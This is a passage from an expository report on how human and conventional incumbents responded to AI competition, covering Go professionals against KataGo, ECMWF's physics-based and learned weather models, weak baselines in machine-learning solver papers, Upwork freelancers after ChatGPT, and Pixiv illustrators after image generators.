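The organisers also limited KataGo's thinking time. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so KataGo still cut his initial lead by about 14 points and 7 points respectively.

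The result was still impressive. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in *go lives*, said that another strong program, FineArt, wins about 90 percent of its casual games against professionals at the same handicap. Morse noted that losing only 7 points in a whole game might suggest that Shin could have kept an even game close, but Morse did not believe this. KataGo's special settings for handicap games were apparently turned down, and Shin was trying to protect a lead by keeping the game simple.

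Shin's second game also shows how memorised knowledge can help. He chose a long and complicated joseki that filled a large part of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse said Shin played it perfectly because he had learned the answers from KataGo beforehand.

Professional Go players have narrowed the gap with programs in the opening, but even the best player still needs a large handicap against them. The programs have also kept improving since 2016, so the overall gap between the best human and the best program may have grown even as humans improved.

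### Why professionals still have work

China, Japan and South Korea each continued to hold major Go tournaments after 2017, when sponsors could have replaced the professionals with programs if they only wanted the best possible play. The rules forbid players to use AI during a game. Spectators want to see which person wins, and a program cannot provide that however well it plays. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) describes a similar situation in chess, where professionals continue to play although machines have surpassed human ability and changed the social meaning of the game.

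The survival of professional Go is therefore poor evidence that improvement protects incumbents. Professionals would probably have kept their tournaments even if their play had not improved since 2015. Translators and radiologists have less of this protection, because most clients want an accurate text or diagnosis and care less about who produced it.

AI has nevertheless replaced part of what professionals used to do for one another. They once met after games to work out which moves were mistakes, but Shin Jin-seo has said that these discussions became almost meaningless once programs could give the answer. Learning from the same programs may also make the games less appealing to watch. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin matches AI's choice in more than 37 percent of his moves, and that many players and fans find the new openings repetitive. If spectators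 value human games partly for their variety, copying AI could reduce the demand that has kept professionals employed.

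## Weather forecasting: physics-based models against learned ones

In weather forecasting, as in chess, the existing method is a computer program. It calculates future weather from the laws of physics, while the newer one is a neural network trained on past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both kinds of model and publishes scores for each. Those scores help to show whether the physics-based model began to improve faster once learned models became serious competitors, around 2022.

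### How the two kinds of model work

Satellites, weather stations and aircraft measure the atmosphere unevenly, so forecasters first have to estimate its state everywhere. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), the centre uses a method called 4D-Var to combine observations with an earlier short-range forecast, giving more weight to more reliable information. Suppose the earlier forecast puts the temperature at 10 °C and a thermometer reads 12 °C. If the thermometer deserves three times as much weight, the estimate is 11.5 °C. 4D-Var does this weighting for the whole atmosphere at once, and looks for a starting state that also fits the observations of the next few hours. Forecasters call the result the *analysis*.

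The physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), starts from the analysis. Its global grid has points 9 km apart (GeoGarage, 2025), dividing the atmosphere into more than six million columns. At each point, the model solves equations for motion, heat and moisture to find how conditions will change over the next few minutes. It then repeats the calculation from the new state until it reaches the end of the forecast. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and other features smaller than the grid spacing.

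ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), has no equations of motion. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe a network with 229 million adjustable numbers. It was trained on ECMWF's analyses for 2016 to 2023 and on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for 1979 to 2017. ECMWF produced ERA5 by feeding old observations into an earlier version of its physics-based model. According to a presentation by ECMWF (2026), the network is first trained to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago, then trained on forecasts of up to 72 hours. A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps, each starting from the last prediction.

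ECMWF's *Annual report 2025* describes the learned forecasts as up to 1,000 times more energy-efficient. Part of the saving comes from a coarser grid, with points 31 km apart. A physics-based model on that grid would have about a twelfth as many columns and could take time steps more than three times as long, so it would need roughly a fortieth of the computing. The learned model would still be about 25 times as efficient. These figures exclude the energy used to train the network and to run 4D-Var before each forecast.

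Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so ECMWF also runs each model many times with slight variations. Such a group of forecasts is an *ensemble*. Its usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), and lower is better:

CRPS = average distance of the members from the outcome − ½ × average distance between members

If half the members predict 10 °C, the other half predict 14 °C and the temperature turns out to be 13 °C, the average distance from the outcome is 2 °C. The average distance between members, counting every possible pair, is also 2 °C. The score is the first average minus half the second, or 2 − 1 = 1 °C.

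### The record before learned models

By a common rule of thumb, physics-based forecasts gained about one day of useful range per decade, so a six-day forecast was about as good as a five-day forecast ten years earlier.

*Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) counts an IFS ensemble forecast of temperature near the ground as a large error if its CRPS is above 5 °C. Over twenty years the share of such forecasts fell from about 7 percent to 3 percent, a relative fall of about 4 percent a year. Nearly all of this improvement came before learned models could compete.

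Forecasts can seem to improve in some years because the weather was easier to predict. ECMWF therefore compares the IFS with forecasts from the older, fixed version of the model behind ERA5. Easier weather helps both, so the comparison helps separate its effect from that of upgrades to the IFS. A chart in ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* shows the lead of the IFS over this benchmark growing fairly steadily from 2009. A reasonable counterfactual trend is therefore continued improvement at about the same pace, with jumps when ECMWF introduced major upgrades.

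### Did the IFS improve faster after 2022?

ECMWF made three main upgrades to the IFS between 2022 and late 2026. Cycle 48r1, in June 2023, refined the ensemble's grid from 18 km to 9 km, which Haiden and colleagues say significantly improved forecasts of tropical cyclone strength. Cycle 49r1, in November 2024, brought broader gains and at first looks like a response to competition from learned models. It reduced the number of large errors in temperature and wind by about 10 percent in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. For temperature, that equals about two and a half years of progress at the earlier rate. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier call it the largest gain in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011. These scores measure forecasts of conditions well above the ground.

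But the IFS had made gains of this size before it had any learned rival. The comparison with 2011 implies one such gain, and the committee that represents ECMWF's member states called the 2024 improvement the largest since Cycle 46r1, which ECMWF introduced in 2019.

The contents of the upgrade also suggest that it was not a reaction to learned models. ECMWF began using more thermometer readings in the analysis, changed how the forecast ensemble represents uncertainty, and used a finer grid for the ensemble of analyses that supplies the forecasts' starting points. Haiden and colleagues cite a 2022 publication for the finer grid, so that work was under way when learned models were only beginning to compete. ECMWF's lead in upper-air forecasts over weather services in other countries also grew. Those services faced the same competition from learned models, so competition alone cannot explain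 why ECMWF improved more than they did.

Not all the scores show a jump, either. Haiden and colleagues found no clear improvement in one of ECMWF's main measures, which is how many days ahead a single IFS forecast of pressure patterns about 5 km up stays above 80 percent correlation with what happened.

The next upgrade, Cycle 50r1, went live on 12 May 2026 and had mixed results. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) reports that, in tests, ensemble forecasts of temperature, humidity and cloud near the ground generally improved by 1 to 5 percent. Temperature forecasts in the tropics worsened by a similar amount, and forecasts of wind and precipitation worsened by 1 to 3 percent. Part of the loss in wind and precipitation came from deliberately narrowing the ensemble's spread, which had been too wide.

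Of the three upgrades since 2022, only Cycle 49r1 stands out in the upper-air ensemble scores. ECMWF does not expect its next technical upgrade, planned for the second quarter of 2027, to change the forecasts. The next main scientific upgrade will probably have to wait for a new supercomputer, so a long gap is likely. This pattern is compatible with the old trend and gives little support to the idea that learned models made the IFS improve faster.

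### ECMWF's response

ECMWF responded mainly by building its own learned model, AIFS. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that ECMWF began running it four times a day in October 2023. AIFS became part of the regular service on 25 February 2025. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF added a learned ensemble of 51 forecasts to run "side by side" with the IFS (ECMWF, 2025). In May 2026, it introduced a second version of AIFS and stopped running outside learned models, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which it had been testing.

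By late 2026 AIFS was better than the IFS at much of what ECMWF forecasts:

| Forecast | Which model is better | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Most upper-air and surface conditions, up to 15 days | AIFS | Errors typically 5–15% lower |
| Precipitation | AIFS | Errors about 10% lower, worth half a day to a day of range |
| Wave height | AIFS | Errors about 10% lower |
| Path of tropical cyclones | AIFS | Worth about half a day of range |
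| Strength of tropical cyclones | IFS for the first four days | AIFS makes storms too weak |
| Two to six weeks ahead | About equal | AIFS has smaller systematic errors |

Estimates of the learned models' overall lead vary. ECMWF's 2026 presentation equates it with about ten years of research on physics-based models. Haiden and colleagues put the lead for single upper-air forecasts at about a third of a day, which physics-based models would take three or four years to gain at their traditional pace of a day per decade. The two estimates may refer to different scores, or the IFS may have been improving more slowly than that pace.

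By 2025, the IFS's upper-air forecasts had nevertheless become slightly better than those of Pangu, an early learned model from the Chinese company Huawei. Haiden and colleagues report that the gap between learned and physics-based models tends to shrink unless developers retrain the learned ones on recent analyses. The IFS may have improved while Pangu stayed the same, or Pangu may have got worse as ECMWF's analyses became less like its training data. Either way, someone forecasting substitution who followed only Pangu would have concluded that the physics-based method was keeping up, even though newer learned models were well ahead.

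It is harder to tell whether ECMWF moved staff or money. Its 2026 presentation divides research into two parallel streams, one for physics-based and hybrid models and one for systems that use machine learning from start to finish, but gives no budget for either. It gives three reasons for continuing the first stream: learned models depend on the 4D-Var analysis, only the physics-based system can supply the full range of products at the required resolution, and independent learned systems have not yet been proven in regular use. It does not list winning back the lead from AIFS as a reason.

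A *hybrid weather model* combines physical equations with a learned component. ECMWF is researching the use of a neural network to correct the IFS's forecasts. For example, if the IFS were regularly 1.5 °C too warm in mountain valleys on clear nights, a network could learn the pattern and subtract the error. This would be borrowing, much like Stockfish's adoption of a neural network. However, the largest recent improvement in the IFS, Cycle 49r1, came from conventional research rather than borrowing.

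### What the physics-based model still provides

ECMWF still describes the IFS as indispensable for fine detail and for interactions between the atmosphere and other parts of the Earth system, such as the ocean. The IFS has a finer grid than AIFS, which matters most in extreme weather. In April 2025, a storm dropped up to 446 mm of precipitation on the southern Alps in 24 hours. Lang and Magnusson found that the IFS and AIFS ensembles both gave early warning of the storm but predicted too little precipitation, and that AIFS fell further short. ECMWF has also run a physics-based model with a 4.4 km grid every day since summer 2023, and that model's errors for temperature and wind near the ground are a few percent smaller than those of the IFS.

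This could be the start of a retreat to tasks where learned models are weaker, although ECMWF started the 4.4 km forecasts before AIFS entered regular service. The set of tasks that only the IFS performs is also shrinking. AIFS began forecasting waves and snow cover in May 2026, and Clare, Hahner and colleagues found in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its first versions of these forecasts were better than those of the IFS. In October, ECMWF (2026) introduced experimental learned forecasts of aerosols and reactive gases. In December, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) presented a learned model that matches the IFS in weeks two to six of the forecast.

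The learned models also need the physics-based system, both for the reconstructed weather they train on and for the analysis that starts every AIFS forecast. Cycle 50r1 produced a more accurate analysis than before, but when ECMWF gave it to the first version of AIFS, errors in temperature near the ground grew by up to 20 percent because the network had learned to start from the old kind of analysis. Developers had to train the second version partly on several months of experimental analyses from the new cycle before the forecasts recovered.

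Better physics-based research does not necessarily delay replacement, because some of it can also improve AIFS. When ECMWF improves the equations that calculate how the weather will change, the IFS can gain on AIFS. When it improves the analysis, AIFS can benefit too, once developers have retrained it. The same will apply to ERA6, the successor to ERA5, which ECMWF expects to begin releasing towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026). Sailing ships that carried coal for steamships similarly helped to keep their rivals running.

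An experimental system called AI-DOP could end learned models' dependence on the physics-based system. It learns from past observations instead of ERA5, and starts each forecast from the latest 30 hours of observations instead of a 4D-Var analysis. Since 2025 ECMWF has developed a prototype that works with live data and can produce a forecast within minutes of receiving the latest observations. If AI-DOP becomes as accurate as AIFS, the physics-based system will lose its role as a supplier of training data and starting conditions, as well as its lead in forecasting.

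### Weak baselines

A new method can also look better than an old one because researchers chose a poor version of the old method or used it badly. This *weak-baseline problem* is common in research on equations for the motion of fluids, which are closely related to those in weather models. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every paper that solved such equations with machine learning and compared the speed with that of a conventional solver. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed that the learned solver was faster, 4 reported that it was slower, and 2 reported similar or mixed results.

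They checked the 76 favourable papers against two rules. The first is to compare solvers at equal accuracy or equal running time. A conventional solver runs far faster on a coarse grid than on a fine one, but less accurately, so timing a rough learned solver against a very precise conventional one is unfair. The second rule is to use an efficient conventional method, because the best one for a problem can be orders of magnitude faster than a poor one.

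Sixty of the 76 papers (79 percent) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 made a fair comparison. Those 14 tended to report smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons from ten papers with a stronger conventional solver. The stronger solver was at least 100 times faster than the original one in nine cases, and it beat the learned solver in seven. Li and colleagues' learned solver, the most cited in the review, was still faster, but its advantage shrank from about 1,000 times to 7. Wang and colleagues' learned solver went from about 1,000 times faster than the conventional solver to 10 times slower, and Hsieh and colleagues' went from two to three times faster to about 1,000 times slower.

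McGreivy and Hakim did not choose the ten cases at random. They mainly picked highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, where good conventional solvers are well known, so conventional solvers may win less often on other problems. They also graded the papers themselves, though they counted a rule as satisfied when they were unsure. Their search ended in April 2023, more than three years ago, and solvers may have improved since.

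Unfavourable results also tend to go unreported. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 papers with 60 others that used a type of network known to be slower than conventional solvers. Eighty percent of the 76 mentioned relative speed in the abstract, but only 8 percent of the 60 did. A forecaster who reads only the published comparisons will therefore overestimate how soon learned solvers will replace conventional ones, even if each published number is accurate.

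The review excluded weather and climate models, so its 79 percent figure does not cover AIFS. ECMWF's comparisons meet both rules for most scores. They compare AIFS with the current IFS, which leads the world's physics-based models in upper-air forecasts, and ECMWF runs both systems. AIFS is usually more accurate and uses less computing, so running the IFS on a coarser grid would save computing but widen the accuracy gap.

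Some comparisons of single forecasts put the IFS at a disadvantage. The usual error measure penalises a forecast twice for putting a storm in the wrong place, once for the storm it predicted there and once for the storm it missed. A blurred forecast gets a smaller penalty. Developers trained the single-forecast version of AIFS to minimise this error, so its forecasts are smoother than those of the IFS. But averaging the IFS ensemble also produces a smooth forecast. In Haiden and colleagues' comparison of pressure patterns, AIFS and GraphCast did better than a single IFS forecast but worse than the IFS average, which takes far more computing because it requires many runs. Comparing one ensemble with another by CRPS avoids this disadvantage, and AIFS still has a clear lead on most measures.

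### Improvement and fairer measurement

The conventional solvers that won seven of McGreivy and Hakim's ten comparisons had not improved in response to machine learning. The original papers had compared learned solvers with inefficient conventional methods, or had run the conventional solver at higher accuracy than the learned one. The IFS did improve in 2024, whether or not learned models contributed.

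Both kinds of change move the expected date of replacement. Suppose a forecaster believes that a learned solver, which doubles in speed every year, has just caught up with conventional ones. If an existing conventional solver turns out to be eight times faster than the one in the comparison, the learned solver needs another three years to catch up. The delay would be the same if engineers had made the old solver eight times faster, but only their improvement would be a response to competition from AI.

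A fair comparison corrects the starting point once, while a response to competition could keep raising the old method's rate of improvement for years. Someone forecasting substitution who mistakes the correction for a response will predict further gains that nobody is working on.

In practice the two can overlap. An engineer who has been using a slow solver may read the review and switch to a better one. The engineer's work then improves, partly because of the challenger, since nobody would have made the comparison without it. But the improvement is limited to what the best existing solver can do.

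## Freelancers after ChatGPT

Unlike professional Go players, who kept their tournaments after AI overtook them, freelancers who write, translate or program for clients had no protection from AI competition. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a client could ask the chatbot for a product description instead of paying someone to write one. Online marketplaces such as Upwork have records of what freelancers did next. On these sites, clients post jobs, freelancers bid with a price and a summary of their experience, and each client chooses among the bidders.

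These marketplaces react sooner than ordinary employment because many of the jobs are short. A client who prefers ChatGPT stops posting, whereas an employer has to dismiss workers or wait for them to leave. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that online labour markets have high turnover and little regulation. Each posting lists the skills the client wants. ChatGPT can do much more of some jobs than others, so researchers can use difference-in-differences to compare exposed fields, such as translation, with less exposed ones.

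### Fewer jobs and lower pay

In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 3 million postings from one marketplace into 116 groups of similar skills. By September 2023, postings for skills that ChatGPT could replace had fallen by 25 percent relative to postings for skills it did not affect. Most of that gap came from growth in other work, since postings for replaceable skills fell by only 7 percent. Postings for translation between western European languages fell by 23 percent and those for writing "About Us" pages by 59 percent, while postings for machine learning work grew by 24 percent. The losses were mainly in jobs lasting one to three weeks.

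Demand for writing kept falling. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, found that content writing postings on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as postings overall in the two years after early 2023.

The evidence on programming is mixed. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found that web developers got more work and earned more after ChatGPT's launch, while translators got less work and earned less. Chin and colleagues report that web development's share of Upwork postings fell by 2 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but mobile development's share rose by slightly more.

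Freelancers' pay also fell. *AI and jobs* cites research by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, who found that freelancers in writing-related work got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 percent less. According to INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, the same researchers found that top performers had the largest losses.

Lower earnings could mean that freelancers cut their prices to compete, but there are other explanations. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to March 2026. It measured how well freelancers' profiles and posted hourly rates predicted how many contracts they won. In the fields most exposed to AI, education, experience and reputation became about 8 percent less important after ChatGPT, compared with a field with no exposure, and price became about 1 percent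 more important. Clients also moved work from expensive freelancers to cheaper ones. These changes were still growing at the end of the period.

The average price of work can therefore fall even if nobody charges less. Suppose one translator charges $40 an hour and another $20, and each works 50 hours, so clients pay $30 an hour on average. If clients move 20 hours from the first translator to the second, the average drops to $26. Siddiq and Zhang report that posted rates seem to have been stable, which fits this explanation better than widespread price cuts. However, 61 percent of the contracts had a fixed price, and freelancers can bid low on those without changing their posted rates.

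Averages can also make freelancers' position look better than it is. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes research in which clients' budgets for automatable jobs rose 5.7 percent after ChatGPT's release, while applications per job rose 8.6 percent. If clients gave their simplest and cheapest jobs to AI, the average budget of the remaining jobs would rise even if no freelancer got a better rate.

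Price cuts may also do little to delay substitution. A translator who halves their fee may win the job from another translator, which leaves AI's share of the work unchanged. The cut delays substitution only if the client would otherwise have used AI.

### Where freelancers sent their bids

Shun Yiu, Robert Seamans, Manav Raj and Ted Liu studied how freelancers changed their bidding on Upwork. Their study has had several versions, starting with *Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (2024), and these versions seem to differ on whether freelancers turned to higher- or lower-value jobs.

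Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, summarises a working-paper version that used about 6.6 million monthly bidding records from 312,143 freelancers. It focuses on freelancers who had been active on the site for at least three months when ChatGPT appeared. They sent 51 to 62 percent fewer bids afterwards, and the drop lasted nearly a year. Total earnings and contracts on the site held steady while new freelancers joined.

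Part of such a drop would happen anyway, because some of the people active on any given date soon lose interest or find other work. In slides from October 2024, the researchers dealt with this by using June 2021 to May 2022 as a comparison period. That removes ordinary turnover and seasonal changes only if the two years would otherwise have been alike, which is a strong assumption so soon after the pandemic had changed the demand for remote work.

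The published version, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, compares freelancers who were more exposed to AI before the launch with those who were less exposed, and also compares freelancers of different skill levels. A general slump on Upwork would affect both groups, so it would not distort the result.

According to the slides, a freelancer changed field if they sent most of their bids to a different specialism than in the previous three months. Someone who sent 12 bids for translation and 5 for editing, then 4 for translation and 9 for editing, would count. That person was already bidding for editing work, so a change of field need not involve a new skill.

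The two accounts of the results differ as follows:

| | Working paper, as Knowledge at Wharton reports it | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Change of field | More common where demand had fallen, as in copywriting and translation | More common among freelancers more exposed to AI |
| Value of jobs sought | Lower in fields that attracted more freelancers, such as software and data analysis | Higher among freelancers more exposed to AI |
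| Measure of value | Share of bids for contracts over $1,000 | Bidding for higher-value contracts, relative to less exposed freelancers |
| Highly skilled freelancers | Shifted more of their bids to low- and mid-value jobs | Less likely to bid less, change field or seek higher-value jobs |

Both results on value could be correct because they concern different groups. A translator who used to bid for $200 jobs might move into a field where jobs pay $600, which would raise the average for exposed freelancers. A software developer who faces many new competitors might start bidding for $700 jobs as well as $1,500 ones, which would lower the average in fields with more competition. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT can also write software, so many developers would count as exposed.

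The published result is also relative to less exposed freelancers. Suppose high-value contracts fell from 30 to 20 percent of bids among less exposed freelancers and from 30 to 25 percent among more exposed ones. Difference-in-differences would then show the more exposed freelancers moving upmarket by 5 percentage points, although both groups had moved down.

For skilled freelancers, the two versions may even describe the same finding. If skilled freelancers were less likely than others to seek higher-value jobs, they moved towards lower-value ones relative to others. Both the slides and the published version also report that skilled freelancers changed fields less. The researchers' explanation is that changing fields would mean giving up expertise that is useful in only one field.

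The published version is better evidence of how exposure to AI affected freelancers, because its comparison is based on exposure. But it concerns bids, and a freelancer can bid for a $2,000 contract without being able to win it. A translator who leaves for another field is also retreating, in Adner and Snow's sense, but this doesn't improve human translation.

### Moving into programming

ChatGPT can turn a request in plain English into working code, so programming is an obvious field for threatened freelancers to move into. In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for such moves in 1.6 million jobs on a large marketplace between September 2021 and August 2023. They grouped the jobs into 1,082 small markets by the skills required and compared the 917 that were more exposed to language models with the rest. Relative to the less exposed markets, the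 number of jobs in the more exposed ones fell by 22 percent and their total value by 32 percent. Bids fell by only 17 percent, so more freelancers competed for each job.

Competition rose most in programming:

| Change relative to less exposed markets | Programming | Other exposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs posted | −20% | −24% |
| Bids | −9% | −24% |
| Average bids per job | +20% | +8% |

The last row does not follow exactly from the other two because of how the study handles markets with very few jobs. The difference in jobs posted could be due to chance, but the differences in bids are too large for that. Liu and colleagues found no more newcomers in programming than in other exposed work, and concluded that freelancers already on the site had moved into programming. Programming jobs paid about 44 percent more than others. Yiu and colleagues' working paper instead reported a surge of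 new bidders in software, especially from abroad, so the source of the extra competition may differ between sites.

Liu and colleagues then followed 132,260 freelancers who had bid both before and after ChatGPT's launch. For each job, they calculated what share of the required skills involved programming. This share rose by 2.3 percentage points more among freelancers who had bid only for exposed work than among those who had bid only for less exposed work. The rise was 7.0 points for freelancers with a perfect rating and 1.4 points for everyone else.

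These figures do not show that anyone learned to program. Suppose a freelancer divides her bids equally between building websites and writing advertisements. If she stops bidding for the advertising work, her programming share could double without her learning anything new. Programming already made up about 36 percent of the skills in the jobs that top-rated freelancers bid for, so many of them were probably in this position.

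Shifting towards programming seems to have helped freelancers in exposed work. Those who stayed in exposed work and did not shift earned 21 percent less than freelancers in less exposed work. Those who shifted had no significant loss, and their earnings per bid rose by 12 percent. But most of those who shifted had already been successful, and they might have coped better than others in any field.

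Liu and colleagues found that skilled freelancers moved between fields more than others, while Yiu and colleagues found that they moved less. The two teams measured skill differently. Liu's team counted freelancers as skilled if they had a perfect rating or, in a second test, if they had earned anything before ChatGPT. Three quarters of the freelancers had no reviews, so the comparison was largely between people who had won work and people who had not. Yiu's team used the skill level clients had asked for in the jobs a freelancer had completed. A freelancer who had done a few simple jobs and been reviewed well would count as skilled by Liu's measure but not by Yiu's. Liu's team also counted only moves towards programming, while Yiu's counted moves to any field.

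For an established programmer, the extra competition comes from other people who can now do more with AI's help. If a forecaster measures the human baseline by what freelancers deliver, that baseline will therefore include some of AI's own progress.

### Learning new skills and losing old ones

Freelancers have no employer to train them, so those who change fields have to teach themselves. For *Upskilling with Generative AI*, Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 freelancers about how they use AI to learn new skills, and interviewed 20 of them. The largest groups worked in writing and data analysis. Many used AI to divide a new skill into manageable steps and fit the learning around paid work. They did not rely on it as their main teacher, because its advice was often generic or inconsistent and they had to check it.

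In interviews, freelancers seemed to be learning skills that would bring in work soon and giving less attention to longer-term development. Imteyaz and colleagues call this a shift from "learning-as-growth" to "learning-as-survival". They also found that freelancers had trouble proving skills they had learned from AI, because they had no certificate or past client to vouch for those skills. Freelancers may therefore improve without winning more work, which weakens their reason to keep learning.

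Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that AI is making freelancers less skilled. Clients produce a first draft with AI, then hire a freelancer to correct it for less than they once paid for original work. A writer who spends the day correcting AI drafts gets less practice at writing. If AI later makes fewer mistakes, the correction work disappears too, and the writer has lost the old skill without gaining a new one. Rajpal cites the precedent of translation, where correcting machine output became a standard job at a lower rate than translating from scratch, even though finding errors in fluent text can be harder.

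The two papers are compatible, because a person can learn to use several new tools while getting worse at an old craft. But neither measured anyone's ability. Imteyaz and colleagues relied on a small group's accounts of their own learning, and Rajpal's position paper draws on other people's research and an unfinished set of interviews. The papers also aren't independent, since Rajpal co-wrote the Imteyaz study and cites it for the shift to survival learning.

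Evidence about pay only partly supports Rajpal. Chin and colleagues found that fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher for AI-related jobs than for other jobs in the same category and month. They count improving AI's output as AI-related, but they also count building AI into software, which may account for much of the difference. They also cite earlier Upwork research, which found that simple tasks done with AI were becoming more common and paying less.

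Siddiq and Zhang's results give a further reason to expect freelancers to study their fields less deeply. If clients in exposed fields care less about experience and education than they used to, a freelancer gains less from spending a year becoming an expert. The estimated change is a modest 8 percent over more than three years, and because it concerns what clients look for, it cannot show whether freelancers have studied less.

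### Whether the work got better

These studies of freelancers after ChatGPT counted postings, bids, contracts and earnings, or asked people about their learning. None measured the quality of finished work. Even a clear improvement in applications is weak evidence that the work improved. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied a marketplace that introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. Freelancers with access to it wrote letters that matched the job descriptions more closely, and clients called them back more often. But the link between a well-matched letter and a callback weakened by 51 percent, presumably because clients could no longer treat such a letter as a sign of effort or ability.

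*Threatened by AI* (Lysyakov and Viswanathan, 2023) covers an earlier case that comes closer to measuring improvement, on a site where clients held logo design contests and paid the winner. The site then introduced an AI system that made simple logos. According to Maryland Smith's *Design AI Poses a Threat to Human Designers' Jobs* (2022), the system took a significant share of the simpler work. Some designers who had relied on that work left, and more capable ones moved to contests for complex designs.

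Designers who had often won contests also changed what they submitted. According to passages of the paper that appear on the annotation site Hypothesis (2025), the emotional content of their designs rose by 9.8 percent and the complexity by 17.1 percent. They also submitted 30 to 60 percent more designs per contest. Unsuccessful designers entered more contests, but their designs did not change in emotional content or complexity.

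This looks like deliberate improvement in response to a threat, at least among the best designers. The AI system was a service for clients, so designers had less opportunity to borrow from it than freelancers later had with ChatGPT. Lysyakov and Viswanathan also compared the designers with similar ones in a control group, so a general change in fashion is a less likely cause. The main doubt is whether the designs were better. Earlier research linked emotional content and complexity to how people judge images, but a logo often works because it is simple. Designers who moved to more demanding contests would also have submitted more complex designs because the clients there wanted them. Stronger evidence would show the same designers producing logos that clients preferred in the same kind of contest.

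Client ratings cannot settle whether freelancers in writing, translation and code have improved since ChatGPT. On the site Liu studied, freelancers who had reviews almost always had the highest possible score, so their ratings could not rise. Finished work would be better evidence. Researchers could collect translations of similar difficulty by the same people from 2021 and 2026, hide the dates, and ask experts to grade them. They would also need the hours and price for each job, because a freelancer who delivers the same quality in half the time has improved too.

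Grading the same translators in both years would prevent a selection effect from weaker ones leaving the work. Comparing languages that AI translates well with those it translates badly would help show whether AI caused any improvement. Researchers could also give each translator two new texts of equal difficulty and allow AI for only one, to distinguish borrowing from AI from an improvement in the translator's own skill. They could compare the text translated without AI with the translator's 2021 work, as long as that was also done without machine translation.

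## Illustrators and photographers after image generators

Many illustrators and photographers post their work on public websites to attract followers, then sell those followers subscriptions, books or commissions. The sites record every upload, so researchers can see whether artists posted more or less after image generators appeared. Uploads measure output more directly than the bids and contracts used in studies of freelancers, although they exclude pictures that artists never post.

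### Fewer illustrations on Pixiv

Pixiv is the world's largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. The NovelAI image generator, launched on 3 October 2022, produced pictures in this style from written descriptions for as little as $10 a month. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses about 10.5 million Pixiv posts from April 2021 to March 2023 to study how established artists reacted.

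By November 2022, AI images made up about 22 percent of new illustration posts but only 4 percent of comics. A comic has to show the same character in panel after panel, and the generator changed the details every time. For example, two pictures of a guitarist from the same prompt showed different shirts and guitar fittings. Comic artists faced much less competition from AI, so Kim and colleagues used them as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences estimate. Before the launch, the two groups' uploads had followed similar trends.

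Among established artists, only 0.49 percent of the 674,668 illustrators and 0.27 percent of the 59,887 comic artists used AI for more than half of their later posts. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90 percent of all AI content. Those who mainly used AI uploaded an average of 15 posts a month, about ten times as many as established illustrators.

Over the six months after the launch, established illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 percent relative to those of comic artists, or by 11.3 percent excluding AI posts. For an average illustrator, that is about one fewer picture. The most prolific 1 percent cut their uploads by about 15 percent, while the least prolific half posted about 7 percent more. Kim and colleagues suggest that less experienced illustrators may have used AI for first sketches, a use their data would not show.

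Kim and colleagues also looked separately at commercial creators, most of whose posts linked to sites where people could buy their work. Commercial illustrators' uploads fell by 14.3 percent relative to commercial comic artists', compared with 9.4 percent among other creators. Much of this difference is because commercial comic artists posted about 12 percent more after the launch, relative to other comic artists. The same estimates imply that commercial illustrators posted about 6 percent more relative to other illustrators, so illustrators with money at stake do not seem to have cut back more than hobbyists did.

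### Lost attention

Pixiv users bookmark the pictures they want to keep. After the launch, illustrations by people gained 28 to 32 percent fewer new bookmarks a month relative to comics. Bookmarks for the two had already diverged briefly before the launch, which Kim and colleagues attribute to an unusually large comics fair in August 2022.

Kim and colleagues followed each post over time, so their estimate of the drop in bookmarks depends on pictures that were already online before the launch. Because those pictures had not changed, the drop does not mean that illustrators were posting worse ones. After the launch, viewers had many more pictures to choose from.

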